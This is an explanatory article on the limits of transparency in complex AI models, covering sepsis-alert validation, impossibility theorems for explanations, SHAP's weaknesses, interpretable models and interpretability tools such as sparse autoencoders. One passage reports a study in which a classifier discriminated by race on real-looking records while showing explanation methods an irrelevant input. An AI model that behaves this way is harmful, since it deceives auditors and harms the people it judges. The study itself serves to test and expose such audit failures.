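# The limits of transparency in complex AI models, and the turn to continuing tests and governance in high-stakes sectors

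## What transparency means and where opacity comes from

In the study and regulation of artificial intelligence, transparency means that information about a model is available to the people who need it. A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works. Transparency and opacity became practical concerns for hospitals, banks, insurers, courts and law firms when they started to buy models that learn from data instead of software that follows rules written by a programmer. The company behind such a model can usually describe how it trained the model and how well the model scored in tests. But even its engineers often cannot explain why the model gave a particular patient or borrower a high score, and the buyer has less information than they do. One response is to demand more information and better explanations. Another is to test the model before use, keep testing it afterwards, and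 make someone answerable for the results.

### A hospital buys a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals buy software that scans patient records for warning signs. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. It uses 115 items from the electronic record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and consult orders, and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The company tested it on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Of the 233 visits with sepsis, 185 (79.4%) had a flag within 24 hours of onset, and 89.5% of the visits without sepsis had no flag. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct.

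A nurse who sees the flag has to decide whether to drop other work. It helps to know that roughly one flag in nine is correct, which patients the device is not meant for, and what to check first in the record. Knowing how the algorithm works matters much less. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* likewise argues that clinicians don't need detailed knowledge of how a model is built, but should expect false alarms and understand that a lower alert threshold misses fewer cases but causes more false alarms. They should also know whether a score is calibrated, meaning that a score of 60 corresponds to a 60% risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that scores from the most widely used American sepsis model, sold by the health-records company Epic, do not correspond to risk in this way.

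To decide whether to buy a model, the hospital's AI committee needs to know whose patients the vendor used, whether the model will work on the hospital's own wards, and what an accuracy figure measures. For example, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 of Epic's model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. It used the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case of sepsis above a randomly chosen non-case (0.5 is a coin toss). The AUC was 0.86 for each patient's highest score before onset and 0.62 for every prediction counted separately. Both figures are correct, but a committee that hears only the first will expect fewer alarms than the model produces.

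A regulator needs evidence that the product is safe and effective for its stated use. When the FDA classified an earlier product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, it identified measures to reduce each risk to health, including algorithm failure. Bayesian Health had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases detected would exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device, based on the totality of its performance. A hospital would also want to know about the missed target, which is reported on page nine of a ten-page summary.

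A patient may instead want to know that software played a part in the decision, what staff do when a flag appears, and whether the vendor tested the device on people like them. The vendor, Bayesian Health, did not validate the device in children, in labor and maternity units, in patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or in trauma patients whom doctors had not yet stabilized.

### Disclosure, explanation and faithfulness

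Most of what these four parties need is disclosure, meaning information that a vendor gives about a model's data, design, testing, limits and use. The list of untested groups and the missed target are both disclosures, and neither requires anyone to understand how the device arrives at a flag. The company's summary also has gaps. Its entry under "Algorithm Type" is only "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)", which could describe either a one-line formula or a neural network.

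Transparency is more than disclosure, because the information has to reach people in a form they can use. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, uses the term for how clearly "appropriate information" reaches "relevant audiences", including patients and administrators. That information includes the model's "logic", the basis on which it reached a result, to be shared "when available". In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) argued that publishing facts about a model is not enough if clinicians never find them or cannot judge them. They proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, like the panel on a medicine box. The sample label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis or, without further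 evaluation, in an intensive care unit. Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a draft that still needed rigorous testing.

An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so it serves as its own explanation. For more complicated models, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the output. Many of these methods change the inputs and record what happens to the output, as *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes. They do not examine the model's internals. The most common kind of post-hoc explanation in business and medicine is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the result. SHAP is the best-known feature attribution method, and there are mathematical proofs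 of what such shares cannot convey.

Bayesian Health's screen also lists clinical factors "potentially contributing" to each flag. The list looks like a post-hoc explanation, though the company's summary does not say how it is produced, and "potentially" leaves unclear whether the factors affected the score. Suppose the screen lists a high lactate level and a fast pulse, and the nurse confirms both, but the score crossed the threshold mainly because a doctor had just ordered an infectious-disease consult. The explanation would make clinical sense but have low faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A nurse cannot check faithfulness at the bedside because faithful and unfaithful lists look the same on the screen.

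### Three sources of opacity, three remedies

The sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its causes in 2016, and most later writers start from her scheme. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies it to medicine, gives three causes: intentional concealment, where the owner keeps the model secret; technical illiteracy, where the person looking at the model lacks the training to follow it; and "cognitive mismatch", where the model's calculations do not fit the way people reason.

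Each cause of opacity needs a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes countering secrecy with laws that push decision-makers toward open-source systems, but concedes that companies and governments have strong interests in avoiding this. It proposes addressing lack of expertise through education and independent experts who advise the people affected. The main remedy for complexity is to use a model that people can read, though it may be less accurate. Publishing a neural network's weights would not make it less complex, nor would training in statistics give people access to a model protected as a trade secret.

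Epic's two sepsis models show that opacity has separate causes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1, released in 2018, as a penalized logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone with the list of coefficients and some training can follow it. Version 1 was also proprietary, and any opacity it had for outsiders came from secrecy or their own lack of training. Version 2, from 2022, combines many decision trees, so publishing it in full would help outsiders understand it, but much less than publishing version 1 would. Version 2 was more accurate at all four health systems in the study (AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84). Some of that gain may not come from using a less readable model, because Epic also corrected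 other faults in the method and let hospitals tune the new model to their own patients.

Burrell's middle category, technical illiteracy, needs to be broader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and that even a fully competent engineer may be unable to work through a model with too many connections. "Illiteracy" is the wrong word for this case, because the engineer understands every step but could not complete them all in a lifetime.

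There is dispute over how much of the opacity in commercial products comes from complexity and how much from choice. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as intrinsic to large models because even someone with full access to the weights may not be able to find what caused a given output. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a vendor can disclose a system's objective and training data however complicated the model is, and that institutions that would like to avoid accountability have reason to overstate the difficulty. The two positions are compatible because difficulty in tracing a single output doesn't prevent a vendor from disclosing other information a buyer might ask for. For example, Bayesian Health's summary uses the term "AI/ML", but a company can specify "boosted trees" or "neural network" however complex its model is.

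### What a person can read in five kinds of model

Complexity comes in several forms. The easiest model to read is a short scorecard. Doctors use one called CURB-65 to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. All 32 possible combinations of answers and their six possible totals would fit on one sheet. Mistakes are easier to spot in a readable model. Sendak and colleagues recall a pneumonia model, described by a Microsoft Research team in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor would notice a point deducted for asthma on a scorecard, but could miss the same mistake in a larger model.

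A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. For example, it may check whether a patient's lactate is above 2 and, if so, whether the patient is over 70. This lets inputs interact, so that age can affect the prediction for one patient and not for another, and a reader can see the interaction in the tree. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, which makes it hard to understand as a whole. But one patient's path through it has at most ten questions, so a person can check a single prediction even when the whole tree is too large to understand.

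An ensemble of decision trees is harder to interpret than a single tree. In gradient boosting, the method behind version 2 of Epic's model, training adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. With 300 trees, each five questions deep, a patient's score is the sum of 300 small numbers from up to 9,600 end points. A person can read any one tree, but it means little without the trees it corrects. The main obstacle is interactions between inputs. The effect of a high lactate depends on other inputs through dozens of trees, and 115 inputs form 6,555 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Still, every question in every tree is about a named input, such as lactate or age.

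The variables in an image network don't have meaningful names. The inputs are pixels, and a single pixel of a chest X-ray means nothing on its own. The network passes the pixels through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values below it and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, often tens of millions of them. Units in the first layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers to combinations of those. Training produced these variables, and nobody labeled them. A radiologist who asks what unit 412 measures may get a set of X-rays on which it was most active, and then has to guess what they have in common.

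Language models are also hard to interpret, partly because they have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Another reason is that they represent more concepts than they have units, so training packs several concepts into the same unit and spreads each concept over many units (researchers call this superposition). Even a correct label for one unit would therefore be a list of unrelated things. Researchers have tools that can separate some of these concepts. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* describes the practical result for a lawyer with an AI-written contract summary, which may be accurate even though it remains unclear which passages the model relied on. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the answer considerably, so an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next.

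The opacity discussed so far concerns how a finished model gets from input to output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from "learning opacity", the difficulty of understanding why training produced this model and not another. Training involves feedback and can be sensitive to small differences at the start. A committee that asks why an updated alert now misses patients it used to catch is asking about learning, so even a perfect explanation of each flag would not answer its question.

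### The supply chain

Few professionals get a model directly from the people who made it. Dutta and colleagues describe a case involving only two organizations, Epic and the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham. Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits. Epic's customers are entitled to see the full details of how the company developed the model, but the wider public is not. Some information is also shared informally. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source for Epic's own accuracy figures.

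The chain is longer when a product rests on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build. For a tool that drafts discharge letters, an AI developer trains the language model and holds the weights, the training data and the complete test results. It publishes a model card, a standard summary of purpose, data, performance and limits, but leaves out much of what its engineers know (independent groups now score developers on how much they publish). A software company rents access to the model, writes instructions for it, perhaps connects it to a library of clinical guidelines, and sells the result to the hospital. If the company cannot see the weights, it can study the model only by varying the request and comparing the answers. Its brochure may mention the underlying model in one line and omit the instructions, which the company regards as a trade secret.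 The hospital's IT department then chooses settings that the doctors never hear about. A doctor who opens the draft letter sees only a text box and perhaps a warning to check for errors. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the doctor will hear of it only if the developer, the software company and the IT department each pass on the notice, and any of them may fail to.

### Validation, monitoring and drift

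A buyer who cannot tell how a model works can still measure what it does. Validation tests whether a model performs well enough for a stated use, and external validation does so with data from outside the model's development. Wong and colleagues studied a sepsis model this way, using 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended, and no vendor document would have revealed this. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to validate the model locally.

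Before letting anyone act on the model's scores, Mass General Brigham ran the model for five and a half months in 2024. It scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

Monitoring is the same kind of measurement, repeated after the model goes into use. It is meant to catch drift, a change in data, practice or the model itself that alters performance over time. For example, a laboratory may switch to a new lactate test, or the vendor may send an update. The alert can also cause drift by changing what doctors do. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues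 computed accuracy weekly and detected no drift, but their clinicians never saw the scores, so the test could not have detected drift caused by doctors responding to alerts.

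## Mathematical limits on explaining complex models

An engineer with the full model and enough time could check whether the factors on a nurse's screen are the ones that raised a sepsis score. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether that engineer could also write an explanation that is exactly right and short enough for the nurse to read, and most of the results are negative. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model and what counts as an explanation, and those assumptions fit a tool that drafts letters much better than they fit a short decision tree.

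### The four-way impossibility

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof rests on one inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)]+\mathbb{E}[L|e_X|+2\log(L|e_X|+1)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)]+c$$

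- $X$ is an input, such as a patient's record, and $Y$ is a correct output, such as the discharge letter a good doctor would write. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the cases that occur in practice.
- $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the model produces that output. Its negative logarithm is the log perplexity, which is small when the model performs well. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits.
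- $|e_X|$ is the length in characters of a completely faithful explanation for input $X$, and $L$ is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text).
- $C(Y\mid X)$ is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints $Y$ when given $X$. It is small if the output follows from the input by a simple rule.
- $c$ is a constant that is the same for every model.

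The expected log perplexity plus the expected length of the explanation is at least the expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant and a logarithmic term. If the environment is complex, this lower bound is large, so either the model performs badly or the explanation is long.

An explanation is "completely faithful" here if a program fixed in advance can use it to compute the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Given such an explanation, a standard compression method can assign each output a code word about as long as its log perplexity, so that likely outputs get short code words. The explanation and the code word together amount to a program that prints the output $Y$ from $X$, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program.

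Suzuki and Wang's inequality uses the length of an explanation instead of its interpretability, because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of interpretability. A short explanation may still be impossible to understand, but every interpretable explanation must be short enough to read, so an impossibility proof only has to rule out explanations of that length. The weights of a downloadable language model, for example, are a completely faithful explanation of it. Even after heavy compression, a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at normal speed gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take seven years. The theorem also rules out long explanations that are easy to follow because they are regular, like "01" repeated a million times, since such a text has a short description that would itself serve as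 a short explanation.

The inequality places only a weak limit on explaining a single output. A program can always contain the output and print it, so $C(Y\mid X)$ is never much larger than the output. For a model that either flags a patient or does not, the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality holds trivially. For a 300-word letter, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than 300 words, which a doctor could read. It is much more restrictive when one explanation has to cover the model's behavior on thousands of records, because thousands of letters together can contain far more information than one.

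Noise is a further problem, because good doctors may write different letters from the same record, and no model can predict random differences. Log perplexity is then large even for the best possible model, and may satisfy the inequality on its own. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if they measured complexity by entropy, the standard measure of randomness, their bound would imply nothing about length. They prove that the two measures can differ by any amount, but their example is an artificial environment in which the only correct answer is one long string without any pattern. A perfect model and a faithful explanation must both contain the whole string. Medical language presumably lies somewhere between that string and pure noise, but nobody can calculate where, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general.

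Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete. This is sensible advice, but their theorem doesn't measure how incomplete an explanation is. An explanation that is wrong about one case in a billion fails to meet their definition, just as an invented one does.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, allows for degrees of error. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, though these could be very few. This is true almost by definition, because a model that a short program could match everywhere would not be complex. For functions whose output changes at a limited rate, Rao finds that the complexity of an adequate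 explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes a model with 115 inputs hard to summarize. An explanation that only has to hold in one region, such as for patients similar to a given patient, can be much simpler. Rao also proves that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The theorem does not exclude regulations that tolerate a stated amount of error or limit how complex a model may be.

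### Two models with the same SHAP values

Banks and hospitals rarely ask for a complete account of a model. They ask which inputs counted for this applicant or this patient, and the usual tool for answering is SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it for models that even experts struggle to interpret. They proved that, within a certain class of methods, only one way of sharing out the credit has a set of desirable properties. The idea comes from game theory. Imagine that the inputs join a team one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the model's average output when it joins. Its SHAP value is that change averaged over every possible order of joining:

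$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $J$ is a group of inputs that does not include $j$. The term $v(J,x)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $J$ keep this person's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $J$ come before $j$.

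A lender might score applicants on two facts, with $x_1=1$ if the applicant has missed a payment and $x_2=1$ if the applicant's credit card is at its limit. Each fact is true of half the population, independently of the other. The lender could use either of two scoring models, where 1 is the best score. The first is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one fact is true and 0 otherwise. The second is $g=1-0.5x_1-0.5x_2$.

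| Missed payment ($x_1$) | Card at limit ($x_2$) | XOR | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An applicant with both problems scores 0 under either model. The SHAP calculation starts from a model's average output, which is 0.5 for both. For XOR, fixing $x_1=1$ leaves the average at 0.5, and then fixing $x_2=1$ lowers it to 0. The missed payment therefore changes the average by 0 if it is fixed first and by −0.5 if it is fixed second, and its SHAP value is the mean of these, −0.25. For $g$, fixing one input lowers the average to 0.25 and fixing both lowers it to 0, so the missed payment contributes −0.25 in either order. The two inputs play the same role in each model, so the SHAP values are (−0.25, −0.25) for both XOR and $g$.

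The applicant now catches up on payments and pays down the card. The score rises to 1 under $g$, as the applicant would expect from the explanation, but stays at 0 under XOR.

The applicant can still learn something from the SHAP values. Suppose the applicant knows only these values and that scores lie between 0 and 1. The applicant can then work out that solving either problem alone would lead to the same score, between 0.5 and 1. But the score after solving both could be anything from 0 to 1.

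### When an explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a definition. The recipient starts with every function that the model could be, given what they know about it. They rule out the functions that would have made a different prediction, then those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other people than the prediction alone allowed. If all the patterns that the prediction allowed are almost certainly still possible, the explanation is uninformative.

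This test is easy to pass, because an explanation needs to restrict the model only in a tiny region around the applicant. It also differs from faithfulness, since an explanation that just repeats the prediction is faithful but uninformative.

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to SHAP and three other common methods. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. An anchor is a rule that covers the case, such as "income below $30,000 and two missed payments", with the share of cases it covers that get the same result. A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that would get a different result.

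| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a smooth function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree with a known maximum depth |

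The SHAP result holds because SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. When the inputs are continuous measurements, a random sample almost never includes such a person. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore fit any outputs for the people in the sample and still be adjusted elsewhere so that the SHAP values stay the same. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ end points, so once it has used them all to fit the sample, it has no room for such adjustments.

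If a single explanation is uninformative in the table's second column, any finite number of them is uninformative too. Anchors without exceptions and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest are informative even for very complex models, because they determine the model's output across a whole region of inputs. But the search methods used in practice do not guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest.

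The positive result for trees is less useful than it sounds for the models that vendors sell. An ensemble of 300 trees, each of depth five, is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 1,500. Because its depth is bounded, SHAP is formally informative, but the proof relies on a sample of more than $2^{1500}$ people, whereas 32 would be enough for one tree of depth five.

The negative results are also less damaging than they sound, because Günther and colleagues count a function as excluded only if it is certain not to be the model. A credit analyst who has read a hundred explanations may reasonably consider some functions very unlikely, but those functions still don't count as excluded. The researchers leave this kind of reasoning to future work. They also leave text and language models to future work, since their theorems cover only tabular data (rows of named values, like a loan application).

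They suggest adding information about the model to the explanation. Suppose the lender guarantees that solving a problem never lowers an applicant's score. This rules out XOR. Without the guarantee, the SHAP values implied nothing about the score of an applicant who solves both problems, but the same values now imply that it will be at least 2/3.

### Attributions and direct queries

People often use attributions to answer a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would have raised the score, or whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a test in which the user sees only the attributions and has to decide which of two behaviors the model has near a given case. As with a medical test, one can measure sensitivity and specificity. For any form of guessing, the two add up to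 100%. Tossing a coin gives 50% on each, and always giving the same answer gives 100% on one and 0% on the other.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. For any such method, if the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of ordinary size, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 100%.

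The weak point of these attributions is the baseline, because they must add up to a difference from the average and so depend on how the model treats people who are nothing like the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues can give an input any attribution by changing the model's behavior far from the applicant while keeping it fixed nearby. So a positive attribution for income does not imply that more income would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

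This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that training produces. But two other findings suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. In one simple family of models with a single input, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of their experiments. This is consistent with failures in other laboratory tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets. They are reliable for very small changes because they do not depend on a baseline, but they may be wrong about larger ones.

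A more dependable approach is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in an input, and that the user wants to detect any effect of size $\varepsilon$ or more within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that $n$ random queries of a single input never raise a false alarm and have a sensitivity of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

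With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when inputs can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to exceed 90% sensitivity for ten pixels where a watermark might be. A computer can still handle that many, but the same method would be infeasible for all the pixels of an X-ray.

A single query can answer some questions about a model. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant would have qualified with $5,000 more income, and everything else the same, can enter the new figure and look at the result, provided its vendor permits such queries. In practice, though, other inputs tend to change along with income. An applicant who earns more may have just started a new job, which could make the model less likely to approve them.

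These theorems do not prevent a deployer from getting a correct answer to a question like the bank's. A deployer can also query the model to find out whether the sepsis score would have stayed below the threshold if the lactate had been normal. The theorems rule out a short explanation that covers everything a complex model does, and they rule out reliable conclusions from an attribution when the recipient knows nothing else about the model. The question "Why did the model decline this person?" can lead people to expect such an explanation or draw such conclusions.

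### Whether to use an interpretable model instead

Günther and colleagues suspect that post-hoc explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. If so, the explanations are most trustworthy where people need them least, as with a shallow decision tree, which people can read without SHAP. Rudin (2018) had already argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. Rudin recommended that developers build models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start.

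One objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee assumed this when they introduced SHAP, writing that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) replies that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. It also expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

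The evidence for this view concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform about equally well on a dataset. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this set often makes up a large fraction of the possible models for tabular data in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. They trace this to noise. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, for example, so a model's measured performance varies more from sample to sample. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class performs about equally well.

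*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) connects this to interpretability with a geometric argument. It treats all possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, then any ball of that radius filled with good models must contain a good simple model. The more such balls fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, the more good simple models there are. The paper reports that in practice, a single tree about five questions deep can often match an ensemble of boosted trees on tabular data. One of its examples is a competition dataset for which the organizers believed no model could be both interpretable and accurate.

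All of this assumes that simple models come close to complex ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity if the data are noisy enough and the simpler class of models can represent the complex one sufficiently well. A particular hospital's data may not meet these conditions. Rudin co-wrote most of this work, so it is not independent support for the original argument. The better accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model is only weak evidence against that argument, because nobody in the comparison tried to build the best possible readable model.

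Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running many different algorithms first to see whether the search is worthwhile. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. A buyer could ask a vendor for such a comparison, including the accuracy of the best shallow tree or scorecard on the same data. The buyer should also ask how often the models disagree, because two models with the same overall accuracy can give the same applicant different answers. Semenova and colleagues give reasons to expect this disagreement to increase with noise.

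The argument is less convincing for images. A shallow decision tree that tests individual pixels would be useless, so "interpretable" has to mean something else. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points to neural networks that classify an image by comparing it with earlier cases, or that keep different concepts in separate parts of the network, and reports that they were as accurate as unconstrained ones. A radiologist could see which earlier X-ray the network rated as similar and disagree with the choice. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and the radiologist cannot follow that step. This is an improvement on an unconstrained network, but it is still much less interpretable than a five-question scorecard.

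The case for simple models is weaker still for language. The results on Rashomon sets come mainly from tabular data, and no existing scorecard can draft a discharge letter. Suzuki and Wang doubt that a short program could generate text well, because computers did not do so until large language models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis. For now, a hospital that wants a tool to draft these letters has to accept an opaque model. It can ask for partial explanations of particular letters or, as some argue it should, rely on validation instead.

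## Laboratory tests of explanation methods

A hospital that accepts a partial explanation of a drafted letter needs a way to judge whether the explanation is faithful. Nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's output, so researchers test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have.

The easiest test is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanations hardly change, they cannot have depended on anything the model learned. Researchers can also change the input, for example by rewording a sentence, and see whether the explanation changes only when the output does. If an explanation names a cause, they can remove that cause inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In another test, one team trains a model to do something odd, and an auditor who does not know what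 it is tries to find it with the explanation method.

Researchers know the correct explanation only for behavior they planted in the model, and a method that finds planted behavior may still miss behavior that arose by accident. The other tests are better at detecting bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

### Early tests of feature attribution

Saliency maps color each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the weights of image networks and found that some popular methods still produced almost the same map. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which looks convincing because objects have edges. Plain gradients passed the test because randomizing the weights changed their maps.

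*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer could manipulate explanations. SHAP and a related method, LIME, feed the model altered records, many of which describe no plausible person. Slack's team built a classifier that decided by race when a record looked real and by an irrelevant input when it looked artificial. The explanations often attributed the classifier's decisions to the irrelevant input, although it discriminated against real people. This manipulation exploits the dependence on far-away cases that Bilodeau and colleagues later proved in general.

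In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) ran several common explanation methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the score. They may measure different things, but a bank that must give an applicant one list of reasons still has to choose a method.

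A language model has no short list of named inputs that its output can be attributed to, so much of the recent work examines the model's internals instead.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called its activation. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a step called an MLP then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list. The numbers are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, which is called superposition.

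Suppose a model has to store three concepts, say fever, Texas and sarcasm, in two numbers. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation (the two stored numbers) by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the readout for that concept, with negative totals set to zero. If only fever is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readouts are 1 for fever and 0 for the other two. This works as long as the concepts appear one at a time. When fever and Texas appear together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both read 0.5 instead of 1. Neither stored number can be interpreted by itself, since the first rises with fever and falls with both of the other concepts.

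A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on one layer of a finished model. As Ladner and Althoff (2026) write it in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, it computes

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h)=W^{\text{dec}}\,\phi\bigl(W^{\text{enc}}h+b^{\text{enc}}\bigr)+b^{\text{dec}}\approx h$$

- $h$ is the activation of one token.
- $W^{\text{enc}}$ and $b^{\text{enc}}$ turn it into a much longer list of features. The SAE that Ladner and Althoff used for GPT-2 has 24,576 of them.
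- $\phi$ sets most of the features to zero, for example by removing all negative values.
- $W^{\text{dec}}$ and $b^{\text{dec}}$ rebuild the activation from the features that remain.

The sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features at once. At one layer of GPT-2, an average of 74 features are active for a token. Another language model then uses the passages that activate each feature most strongly to write a label for it, such as "mold growth and health implications". This gives a researcher dozens of labeled features to read instead of 768 numbers with no obvious meaning.

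A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore approximates what the layer does rather than describing what the layer contains. Researchers can link transcoders across layers to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

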